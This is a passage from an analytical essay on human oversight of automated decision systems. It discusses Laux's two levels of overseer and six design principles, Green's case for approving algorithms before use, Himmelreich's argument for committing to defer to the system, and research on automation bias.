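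Regulators can put this into practice through what Braithwaite calls the regulatory pyramid. They start with persuasion and move up to penalties only when persuasion fails. The title of his 2022 article, "Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment", sums up the combination. In a benefits office, a reviewer who found a wrongful refusal would first ask why the caseworker had missed the mistake. She might have had only four minutes per file, or the screen might not have shown the relevant payslip. The office would keep disciplinary action for caseworkers who repeatedly ignored the files or tried to hide that they had ignored them.

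This reply addresses Sztompka's worry better than O'Neill's. Even without sanctions, a check takes working time and can distort the work if it measures the wrong thing. The case for routine audits therefore depends on whether they are kept small, examine the decisions themselves, and find enough mistakes to be worth the effort. Political theory cannot show whether they find enough.

### Trust in a named human

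Human involvement can lead people to trust an AI system even when the oversight is poor. In a 2021 experiment, Naomi Aoki found that people initially trusted an AI system more when told that a human remained in the loop. That trust is reasonable if the human catches the system's mistakes, but the participants were responding to the assurance and could not know how well the human would catch them.

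The same problem arises under the AI Act. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, explains that the Act relies on human oversight partly to build trust in AI and so encourage its adoption. The article's subtitle raises the possibility that oversight might instead "induce unwarranted trust". An organisation that wants the public to accept its system has an incentive to advertise that a human oversees it, and can do so whether she spends twenty minutes or four seconds on each case.

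Misplaced trust in human review can leave a claimant worse off than an openly automated decision would. If the benefits office tells her that a computer refused her claim, she may well suspect a mistake and appeal. She is more likely to let a wrongful refusal stand if the office tells her that a trained member of staff reviewed it.

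## Laux's proposal: two levels of overseer and six design principles

An office that tells claimants a person reviewed their cases should be able to show that the person reviewed them well. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from research suggesting that many overseers review poorly. He draws on Ben Green's 2022 survey of oversight policies. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do the work these policies give them. Laux considers the evidence on particular biases still open to debate, but he agrees with Green that the remedy lies in how institutions are designed. He therefore describes the kinds of overseer and how each can fail, and takes six principles from democratic theory for guarding against those failures.

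### Before and after the decision

Laux sorts overseers by whether they have "counterfactual influence" on the initial decision, meaning that it could have been different because of them. People with this influence carry out first-degree oversight, while those without it carry out second-degree oversight and can only correct or reverse a decision after it has been made.

A doctor who receives a suggested diagnosis from an AI system and then chooses the treatment is a first-degree overseer, as is a judge who consults a risk score before ruling on a defendant. First-degree overseers need not be experts. Meta seems to remove most posts that break its rules automatically and to send a smaller number to content moderators, whose training may be fairly light. These moderators are first-degree overseers when their judgement decides whether a post stays up.

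A user who disagrees can appeal, and the case may reach the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review such decisions. In 2022 the Board decided to restore a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. The Board's oversight was second-degree because it could reverse the removal but had no say in the original decision. Audits and other reviews after the event are also second-degree oversight, as is the right under EU data protection law to contest a solely automated decision and have a person look at it.

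The two labels depend on when an overseer can act, not on how well she does it. A caseworker who confirms every refusal without reading the file is still a first-degree overseer, because she could have rejected one. A colleague who rereads the refusals is also a first-degree overseer if she does so before the letters go out, but a second-degree overseer if she does so afterwards. The labels also apply to one decision at a time. An auditor who finds that a system refuses too many part-time workers is too late to influence the decisions in her sample, but if the office then has the system repaired, she has influenced every later decision.

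### Developers who set thresholds

Some systems make decisions that nobody reviews first. Suppose a card company's system estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent and rejects any payment above a threshold set by its developers. Of 10,000 payments, a threshold of 70 per cent might reject 300, and a threshold of 95 per cent only 60. The developers' choice of threshold therefore determines which payments go through. (Laux, who uses card fraud as an example, writes that a higher threshold cancels more payments. That is the wrong way round, but it doesn't affect his argument.)

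The developers look like first-degree overseers by the test of counterfactual influence, but Laux leaves the matter open and would decide it case by case. The answer matters because people can oversee a fully automated system only before it goes into use or after it has decided. If developers do not count, the system has no first-degree overseer, and the deployer's role might shrink to pressing the stop button. Laux thinks that would make human oversight a very weak requirement. He would give developers some oversight duties where a system keeps changing in use, for example because they retrain it on new data, and the deployer cannot keep up with the changes.

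That is a sensible way to share out duties, but it stretches the idea of an overseer. Many people have counterfactual influence over a decision without overseeing it. The official who wrote the rules on unemployment benefit influenced every decision made under them, but we would not normally say that she oversees the software. A developer who sets the threshold at 70 per cent never meets the customer whose card fails at a petrol station abroad, so she can't notice that the case is unusual, as a doctor can with a patient. It seems better to treat the choice of threshold as a decision that itself needs a check.

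### Lack of competence and wrong incentives

Laux groups the ways overseers fail under two headings. They may lack competence, because they are unskilled or susceptible to bias, or they may have the wrong incentives. Combining these headings with the two degrees of oversight gives four areas of concern, which he labels A to D.

| | First-degree oversight | Second-degree oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Lack of competence** | **A.** A doctor cannot tell when a diagnostic system is wrong. | **B.** An auditor lacks the statistics to find bias in treatment recommendations. |
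| **Wrong incentives** | **C.** A caseworker's targets reward quick confirmations. | **D.** An auditor goes easy on a client to win next year's contract. |

An overseer's competence can suffer from too much trust in an algorithm or too little. Besides automation bias, Laux discusses algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human prediction even after seeing that the algorithm is more accurate. He also cites a 2019 study by Jennifer Logg and colleagues, in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The effect was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgement, and among people with expertise in forecasting.

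Laux infers that an untrained second-degree overseer may defer to the system even more than an untrained first-degree one. For example, a clerk handling an appeal may have to choose between the system's prediction and a caseworker's, with no judgement of her own to defend. An expert may instead trust her own judgement too much. This is only a conjecture, but it suggests that a second review may not be more critical than the first.

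"Wrong incentives" include greed and self-interest, but Laux also counts overseers who are bored, tired or too short of time to form their own view. The category also includes loyalty to an employer. In an experiment described by the European Commission, human overseers were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one programmed to be fair, and in interviews they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better training in reading the AI's output would probably not have changed those priorities.

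### Proving that oversight works

Laux proposes six principles for these four areas: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. Audits are a form of second-degree oversight rather than a principle, and the six principles apply to auditors as well as to the people they audit.

Justification ("legitimacy" in Laux's summary table) requires an institution to show why it uses an AI system and that its overseers are up to the job. Laux largely follows Green, who wants public bodies to write a report before they adopt a system and to support their oversight arrangements with evidence, running experiments if there is none. Laux expects the principle to help in all four areas, since a good test would expose both overseers who cannot spot errors and those who have no reason to look for them. The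 test has to suit the role. A doctor needs to know medicine and how to work with the system, while the hospital's auditor may need advanced statistics more than a full medical education.

In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), Laux said he would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy before anyone relies on it, but accepted that such testing is slow and much more expensive than checklists. His example of a checklist was an employer who hands the overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks the box for training.

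The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a correct answer. Everyone agrees that overseers should prevent deaths, but judgements about fairness are harder to mark. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a hiring system whose provider says that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably find the selection fair. The provider's figure does not bind her, because EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context. An exam that marked her down for accepting the result would assume that the selection was unfair, which is the point in dispute.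 Laux himself warns that written justifications can create "illusions of normative certainty".

Transparency requires the institution to publish how its oversight works and the results of any tests, and to disclose whether a person is really involved. Laux mentions chatbots that imitate the pauses and tics of human speech, and organisations can similarly exaggerate human involvement. If the overseers themselves rely on AI, the institution should say so and explain the methods and data. Such disclosure has become more important since he wrote. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, he said that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, work too fast for people to monitor without AI tools.

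Laux expects transparency to help in all four areas too, provided that lay people can understand what the institution publishes. This condition is hard to meet, because a simple statement such as "Staff review 100 per cent of decisions" gives no information about quality, while a full table of error rates may mean little to most claimants. Transparency also depends on the testing that justification requires, which gives the institution something worth publishing.

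### Several people instead of one

Laux expects collective decisions to help with incentives at both levels of overseer, because they guard against bad motives in the same way as Braithwaite's jury of twelve. He is less sure that they improve competence. Members' errors may cancel out in a diverse group, but groups can also follow whoever speaks first or drift towards an extreme view. The result depends largely on the rules for voting and discussion.

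Article 14 already contains one collective rule, which requires two people to separately confirm a match by remote biometric identification. The proposal Laux studied gave no reason for this rule. He suggests it might be meant to counter bad incentives, and argues that if the aim were greater competence, the law should add a third person.

If each reviewer is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right about 90 per cent of the time. Two such reviewers will both be right 64 per cent of the time, both be wrong 4 per cent of the time, and disagree the remaining 32 per cent. If they toss a coin whenever they disagree, they will be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as one reviewer alone.

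Under the biometric rule, however, a match is not confirmed if the reviewers disagree. On the same figures, two reviewers would confirm only 4 per cent of false matches, compared with 20 per cent for one reviewer, but they would also confirm only 64 per cent of true matches instead of 80 per cent. That trade-off may well be worthwhile where a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. A second reviewer can therefore improve accuracy, at least for the kind of error the law mainly aims to prevent.

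The calculation assumes that the reviewers judge separately. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes two versions of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential version, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In the parallel version, neither person knows what the other decided, so neither can simply agree with the other. Both versions take extra staff time and can diffuse responsibility.

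### The right to challenge a decision

Justiciability and accountability concern contestation, meaning challenges by affected people through complaints, appeals or courts. Laux supported proposals to let people complain to a national authority, since critics had attacked the Commission's original text for omitting such rights. An appeal can reveal that a first-degree overseer was careless or had a reason to refuse, so it addresses areas A and C. Laux adds that legal liability could extend to second-degree overseers, which would cover all four areas.

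Contestation depends on the affected person knowing that an AI system was involved, suspecting a mistake and having the energy to pursue it. She also needs an explanation of how the oversight was supposed to work, or she cannot say where it failed. Laux recognises this and relies on justification and transparency to supply the information.

He also suggests considering liability claims against individual overseers where the law does not yet allow them, and notes that doctors already face malpractice claims. This suggestion is in some tension with his later remarks in the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, where he said that oversight should not create scapegoats. He discussed the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash of 2018, who was streaming a television show at the time. He did not excuse her, but he asked whether anyone had checked if she had a phone in the car and why Uber had designed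 such a boring job. A right to sue the overseer would have done little to make Uber answer those questions, so liability fits institutionalised distrust better when the employer can also be held liable.

Accountability can make oversight worse if it applies to only one kind of decision. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, which determined how much support they received. Advisers were allowed to change a classification, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. When only overrides are questioned, it is safest to confirm every classification. An office that wants honest decisions should therefore examine confirmations at least as closely as overrides.

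### Rotation and divided powers

Laux applies the two remaining principles only to second-degree overseers. Periodical mandates, his answer to area D, require rotation by limiting how long an auditor may serve the same client. Under the AI Act, some providers assess their own systems, while others go to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to check whether certain high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. Where providers can choose who assesses them, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) warned that auditors of large online platforms might be captured in this way, and Laux extends the concern to AI.

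Rotation weakens area B, because auditors need time to learn. Suppose it takes a year to understand a complicated system. An auditor with a ten-year limit spends a tenth of her term as a beginner, but one with a three-year limit spends a third of it. Providers might find it easier to mislead the second auditor because she knows less, even though she has little to gain from being misled. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence. He doesn't say how long a term should be, which presumably depends on how quickly people can learn the system.

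The principle of limited competence of institutions calls for a separation of roles, with "competence" meaning legal power. Laux sees a risk that national authorities and notified bodies will try to extend their powers. The more technical skill such a body can show, the more readily others will defer to it, even on matters outside its remit.

Limiting its power is then hard to defend, because the decisions would pass to people who know less. Laux prefers several second-degree bodies with similar skill, so that each could credibly challenge the others. He expects this to help with incentives (area D) and perhaps also with competence (area B). But every body would need its own experts, and people who understand both AI and, say, benefits law are probably scarce.

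### Competition and the hope of repeat business

Laux suggests letting oversight providers compete in a market so that several capable bodies emerge. But he warns that auditors may please their clients to win repeat work, and competition could easily make that worse. If a client can choose between a strict auditor and a lenient one, the strict auditor may lose the contract.

Laux's analogy is the rivalry between Airbus and Boeing. Airbus developed "hard automation", in which the flight system can override the pilot, while Boeing preferred "soft automation", which the pilot can override. The analogy doesn't help much, because the two companies compete to sell aircraft and do not oversee each other. Competition also didn't stop Boeing from fitting the 737 MAX with a system that sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. As the EDPS recounts, pilots struggled to override it, and two aircraft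 crashed, in 2018 and 2019. An airline also very much wants the aircraft it buys to be safe, whereas a company that pays for an audit often just wants to pass it.

Audits of online platforms offer a better comparison. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports, published at the end of 2024. The Big Four accounting firms wrote most of them, and he found the reports "in many ways, not very ambitious". The auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess the platforms' wider risks in any depth.

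An exception was FTI Consulting, which audited X, formerly Twitter. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* describes FTI's opinions as relatively critical, including on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different auditor, BDO. This single case fits Laux's fear of capture better than his hope for competition, though companies change auditors for many reasons.

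It also exposes a weakness in rotation. On paper, X got what rotation is supposed to provide, an auditor with no history with the client. But a client that decides when to change auditors and whom to hire next can punish a strict auditor by replacing it. A fixed term that neither side can shorten or renew would remove both the threat of dismissal and the hope of another contract with that client. Even then, the auditor would want work from other companies, and a reputation for leniency might help it get that work.

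Who chooses the auditor matters most. If a public authority assigned auditors from an approved list and gave more work to those who found real faults, competition would reward skill. Laux says that competition could help if bodies compete on competence, but he does not explain how to make sure that they do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a set of proposals for audits of leading AI companies, recommends standard terms of engagement that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, disclosure of financial relationships, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. Laux's two positions are compatible if safeguards like these are in place, but without them his remedy for overly powerful institutions would probably worsen the problem he wanted rotation to solve.

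### More help with incentives than with competence

Laux summarises the effects he expects in a table, described below, using pluses and minuses and adding an asterisk where he considers the result highly uncertain.

| Principle | A: first-degree, competence | B: second-degree, competence | C: first-degree, incentives | D: second-degree, incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
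| Periodical mandates | Does not apply | May harm | Does not apply | Helps |
| Collective decisions | May help | May help | Helps | Helps |
| Limited competence of institutions | Does not apply | May help | Does not apply | Helps |
| Justiciability and accountability | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Transparency | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |

In the two columns on incentives, Laux expects a benefit from every principle that applies, for a total of ten entries. Of the ten entries in the two columns on competence, six are firm benefits, three are uncertain benefits, and one, for rotation, is a possible harm. Laux bases these predictions on argument and did not measure any of the effects.

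The difference makes sense because an institution can often weaken a bad incentive by changing a rule, for example by ending a bonus for quick confirmations, but it can't create knowledge that way. If a test under the principle of justification shows that doctors miss a third of a system's errors, the test doesn't make them better at finding errors. Someone still has to train them, redesign the screen or withdraw the system.

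For the same reason, some of the firm entries on competence look generous. An appeal improves a caseworker's judgement only if she is told the outcome and has time to learn from it. Publishing her error rate may push the office to hire a trainer, or it may only embarrass her. Institutionalised distrust therefore works best on overseers who could do the job but have reasons not to. Where overseers try hard and still miss errors, defenders of operator control can fairly say that training and better tools should come first, with checks on whether they worked.

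### How later authors use the idea

The EDPS gives the most detailed later treatment, restating the six principles with some changes. Under justification, it calls for detailed reports on why an organisation needs the system and what it expects from it, and it moves the testing of overseers to transparency. It also applies rotation more broadly, to "supervision roles" such as auditors and review panels. It omits Laux's four areas, so a reader could miss that he expects some of the principles to do little for competence, or even to reduce it.

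The EDPS presents the principles alongside other practical measures, including regular external audits, checks on samples of decisions, and the four-eyes principle. But it focuses mainly on real-time oversight by an operator who can step in before a decision takes effect, and it treats institutional checks as support for that operator. It says it is not offering a legal interpretation.

It also raises the objection that institutionalised distrust may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased, which Laux's scheme does not fully address. Two reviewers who both believe that a good employee puts the company first will probably approve the same unfair rejection, and an internal appeals panel with the same outlook will uphold it. Adding people helps only if they do not all share the same fault, which is a strong reason to have at least one check outside the organisation.

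*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) also mentions institutionalised distrust, in one sentence, as a basis for governance, and pairs it with reviews that include operators, auditors, users and affected communities. Including affected communities matters because they are less likely to share the organisation's assumptions.

Laux's later work with Ruschemeier adds an argument for second-degree oversight. They point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because one mistaken confirmation could have many causes. Someone has to compare many decisions, or ask an expert to examine the conditions in which people made them, for example by checking time stamps to see how long each took. The caseworker can hardly do this herself during a shift. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, however, Laux described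 human oversight as what people do while a system is running. That was a short definition for a general audience, but it fits the doctor and the moderator much better than the auditor or the Oversight Board.

### What Laux does not claim

Laux built his model mainly for public bodies. A benefits office exercises public authority and must justify to citizens how it uses that authority, whereas a private company's duties are less clear. He thinks the principles may still be useful in the private sector. The Oversight Board shows that a company can voluntarily set up an appeals body, but the company can usually also weaken such a body.

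In his article, published in October 2023 before the AI Act was final, Laux analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal and the amendments that the Council and Parliament had put forward by then. He left open whether Article 14 covers second-degree oversight. He thought it would go too far to read a duty to test overseers empirically into the proposal, but he wanted technical standards to make organisations disclose how their overseers perform. His six principles are therefore recommendations for designing oversight, and treating them as requirements of Article 14 needs a separate legal argument.

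Laux calls the principles a "general scaffolding" for local arrangements and does not promise that they will make AI safe. He accepts that they conflict and that somebody has to choose between them. Somebody must also decide whether to judge oversight by how well it removes distortions such as bias, as Elster advises, or by whether it produces good outcomes.

Laux still wants people involved in decisions. He recognises that his principles could encourage organisations to compare overseers' performance with the machine's, and that the overseers might do worse. In his view, the essence of human oversight is that people keep control of technology, and distrust should only prevent the worst results and help overseers improve. But his principle of justification makes this position hard to hold in every case. If careful tests showed that caseworkers made a system's decisions worse, and further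 training and checks did not help, the office could not justify their involvement by its results. It would have to defend human control as valuable in itself, give the system more authority, or stop using the system.

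## Two other answers: public approval before use, or deferring to the system

If tests show that caseworkers make a system's decisions worse, the office can reject the system or tell caseworkers to follow its recommendations, rather than defend human control for its own sake. One proposal would have the public or its representatives decide whether to reject a system before anyone uses it. Both options, like Laux's argument, start from the premise that human overseers are unreliable.

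### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world on how people should oversee algorithms in government: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores for criminal justice and child protection. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, which is close to first-degree oversight.

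He sorted the documents by the principle each one emphasises. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, as Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that a person keeps discretion. Seven, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, require "meaningful" human involvement. The counts are a poor guide to how common each approach is, because ten of the fourteen documents on discretion concern the American risk scores he had chosen to study.

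His first objection is that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions does nothing in courts and welfare offices where a person already signs off on the decision, even if only nominally. Discretion helps only if people know when to use it. Police in London, for example, thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were.

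The "meaningful" policies are more demanding, calling for overseers who can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information themselves, much like the people Article 14(4) describes. Green replies that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He also sees a near contradiction in an agency buying an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asking the same staff to spot its mistakes. He accepts that better design might help but doubts that it can fully solve the problem.

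### How an overseer can protect a bad system

The second objection is that requiring human oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It still let judges consider the score at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it may never change one.

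That oversimplifies a little, since a court can consistently hold that a score may tip a close case and that it did not tip this one. His other complaint is harder to answer. People often change how they decide after seeing a score without noticing, so a judge may be unable to say whether it affected her.

Oversight also gives the people in charge somebody to blame. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system.

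Green adds that even a perfect overseer would not remove this objection. If officers caught every false match, the city would still have a system for tracking its residents, and critics would find it harder to argue against the system because it never led to a wrongful arrest. That is a drawback if the tracking is wrong in itself, and measuring the officers' accuracy cannot settle that question.

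### Approval before use

Green's remedy has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must justify that use in writing. Green considers some uses, such as police facial recognition, unacceptable however accurate the system is. For the rest, whether the use is justified depends on how far the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

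| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or for the most part. | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit. |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit. | People decide alone. |

A single benefits system could fall into more than one category. A reliable system might count the weeks for which a claimant paid contributions on its own, since this is arithmetic. Deciding whether she had a good reason to leave her last job takes judgement, so the office would need evidence that the system helps with that task.

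If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must show that the combination works. Green suggests testing it in a laboratory, first with lay people, who are quicker to recruit, and then with the practitioners who would use it. The agency adopts the system only if these tests suggest that decisions will improve and that people can oversee the algorithm. After adoption, it keeps monitoring the system's use, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

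In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval. For cities, the model is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A department that wants a surveillance technology must report on its uses and effects, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting and votes. For state and federal agencies, Green proposes something like the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and explains how it has responded. This is a weaker check than a council vote because the agency still makes the final decision, although a court may review it.

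### What Green and Laux share

Laux took his principle of justification largely from the first of these stages, and like Green he looks to institutional design for the remedy.

Green's and Laux's proposals differ mainly in when the check comes and what it can do. Green's main check comes before anyone uses the system and can block its use. Most of Laux's principles govern the overseers of a system that somebody has already decided to use. In Detroit, rotation and a second reviewer might have caught the false match, but a council vote could have stopped the police from using the system.

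Laux and Green also distrust different people. Laux's four areas of concern cover doctors, caseworkers and auditors, but have no obvious place for the manager who bought the system. Green worries most about that manager and the vendor. This is a gap in the institutional view, at least as Laux first set it out, because the person who chose the system has the strongest reason to believe it works.

Green's proposal has the opposite weakness. The agency writes the report, helps to run the tests and monitors itself afterwards, so an agency that badly wants the system can choose easy test cases, and the councillors probably won't notice. Their vote also can't catch a fault that appears later, such as after the provider has retrained the system. The two proposals would work better together, with councillors deciding whether to admit a system and outside checkers testing both the evidence for it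 and its later performance.

### The burden and politics of approval

Prior approval takes time, and delay can do harm. If the new system would make fewer wrongful refusals than caseworkers do now, every month of hearings leaves some claimants without money they are owed. A council that meets twice a month might manage a dozen careful votes a year. If it also had to approve every retrained version, it would probably start approving them without careful review. Green would limit the procedure to high-stakes uses, which helps, but these are common in welfare, policing and schools.

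Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, objects to broad public participation in AI governance more generally. He argues that it duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and creates moral blind spots. He would rather make the administration more democratic. The resource problem could arise in a benefits office, where the people with a free evening for a public meeting may not be the single parents whose claims the system will assess.

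He criticises the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, and a vote by elected councillors requires much less participation than that. Still, the charge of duplication has some force in the EU, where elected legislators have already decided which uses of AI to ban and which to allow under conditions. The best reply is that Parliament approved a category of use and has never examined the particular system, its error rates or the office that wants it. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* goes further in defending participation. It describes eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, but accepts that democratisation may have drawbacks.

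A more serious worry is that a majority can approve a system that harms a minority. Voters may be keen on a system that looks for fraud among unemployed people and care much less about how often it accuses honest ones. The agency can then answer every complaint by pointing to the vote. That would repeat the second flaw Green identifies, except that the council would provide the false comfort instead of the caseworker. People would first have to agree on his red lines, which would stop only the worst cases.

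One way to avoid the politics is to keep the tests but drop the vote. A contributor to The Parliament Magazine complains that the AI Act assumes human oversight will work, and wants each high-risk use tested to see whether people can follow good advice and correct bad advice. This would be quicker, but nobody other than the experts would have a say in whether a system that passes is welcome.

### Himmelreich's case for deferring

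Green allows that a trustworthy algorithm should make decisions that need little discretion, and that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. Himmelreich (2026) goes further in an academic talk, *Humans Out of the Loop*. He argues that people are bad at overseeing AI because of a metacognitive limitation, a weakness in judging their own thinking, which leads them to mistake difficult cases for easy ones. They then see little need for advice and depart from the AI's advice just when it would help them most.

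Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims, 800 simple and 200 hard. The caseworker and the system are each right on 95 per cent of the simple claims. On the hard ones, she is right 60 per cent of the time and the system 85 per cent, so she plans to follow the system whenever she finds a claim hard. The office would get 930 claims right if she recognised all 200 hard ones, but only 890 if she mistook 160 of them for simple ones and decided those herself.

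Telling the caseworker to defer on hard claims would change nothing, because she already plans to and can't tell which claims are hard. Himmelreich therefore wants decision makers who recognise this limitation to commit in advance to deferring to the system, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast before reaching the Sirens. If the caseworker followed the system on every claim, she would get back to 930.

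He adds that if decision makers do not bind themselves, third parties may do it for them. This needs a separate argument, since Odysseus chose to be bound. The argument is fairly easy to make in a public office, because the caseworker decides about other people's money under rules she did not write, and her employer may already tell her which documents to accept. Binding a patient who is choosing her own treatment would be harder to justify.

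The Maxwell School profile *Johannes Himmelreich* lists talks on this theme from July 2025 onwards but no published paper, so critics have only the outline of the argument. The general premise has support elsewhere. In-Mind discusses a hypothetical AI that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly, compared with 80 per cent for doctors, and how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a doctor overrides 20 of the AI's diagnoses in 100 and catches eight of its ten mistakes. She also replaces twelve correct diagnoses, so accuracy falls to 86 per cent at best.

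Poor self-monitoring can also have the opposite effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice made people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the result may not carry over to a good system. But committing to defer would have made those participants worse off. The case for deference therefore depends on how well the system does the task at hand, which the caseworker is badly placed to judge.

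*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) proposes a less sweeping rule, under which the caseworker follows the AI when it is confident and consults another person or another AI when it is not. This rule does not depend on the caseworker's sense of which cases are difficult. It works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, and somebody would also have to test that.

### What deference would cost

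The most obvious loss from deferring to the system is the caseworker's local knowledge. In the example, she and the system were equally good at simple claims. If she phoned the employer whenever a date looked odd, and so got all 800 of those right, she would again reach 930 and deferring would gain nothing. An office could allow exceptions, but an exception for claims that seem unusual would bring back the judgement that Himmelreich distrusts. Exceptions tied to facts that anyone can check, such as an employer's bankruptcy, would work better.

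Deference could also make it pointless to contest a decision. A claimant who appeals needs someone who is free to disagree with the system, and if the appeals clerk has also committed to deferring to it, the claimant will get the same answer again. Himmelreich limits his conclusion to "some situations", and the commitment should at least not extend to second-degree oversight. Even for first-degree overseers, it is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that they be able to disregard or override an output. Parliament had proposed, as Laux records, that overseers should not interfere where this would increase risks or harm performance, but the final article contains no such limit.

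Responsibility is less one-sided. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns, as Elish did, against making the human a scapegoat. A caseworker under orders to confirm every recommendation could not have prevented a wrongful refusal, so the blame moves to whoever gave the order, which is where Green wants it. But although someone would answer to the claimant for the rule, nobody would have considered her case.

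Skills may fade as well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that people stay competent to oversee an AI system through practice, and that the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. After five years of confirming recommendations, a caseworker might be little use to an appeals panel or to an office whose system had failed.

Philosophers raise a related objection about belief. Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* considers the view that a reliable AI's output should replace a user's own reasons rather than add to them, and finds that familiar worries about uncritical deference grow stronger when the AI is opaque. But a caseworker can act on a recommendation without believing it. An office could require her to confirm the refusal but let her record her doubts, so that a reviewer could look first at the claims she doubted. This would use some of her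 knowledge, though only to prompt later corrections.

Himmelreich shares the institutional view's premise that people should not rely on their own judgement in the moment when they have reason to expect it to fail, and that others may design rules to guard against that failure. His argument is about competence, and he says little about motives. But somebody must certify that the system deserves deference, and a manager who hopes to cut staff has a strong incentive to do so. On the institutional view, that decision would need its own checks. For example, the commitment to defer might lapse after a year unless someone outside the office had retested the system on new claims.

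## Do individual overseers catch the system's errors?

Operator control assumes that a trained person with enough time and authority will notice most of the system's bad recommendations. An office that tells its caseworkers to defer to the system has concluded that they cannot distinguish good recommendations from bad ones. Experiments and field studies can test the assumption behind operator control.

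The number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. A good study therefore looks separately at the cases where the system is wrong, or compares the decisions people make with its help to those that they or the system would make alone.

### Pilots, radiologists and a hundred experiments

Much of the early research on automation bias used flight simulators. The World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox cites studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time, even though they could have checked information that would have exposed the problem.

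*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, describes a similar experiment in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent, and very experienced readers' from 82 to 46 per cent. A system in clinical use would make far fewer mistakes, so the experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice.

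Other researchers found algorithm aversion instead. A 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* combined more than a hundred studies and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises the analysis as showing that performance fell in decision tasks and when the AI was better than the people, and rose when it was not. Defenders of operator control can reply that an average over a hundred designs does not show what a good design can do. The more recent studies are more useful here because several involve professionals doing something close to their own work.

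### Biased recommendations in hiring and lending

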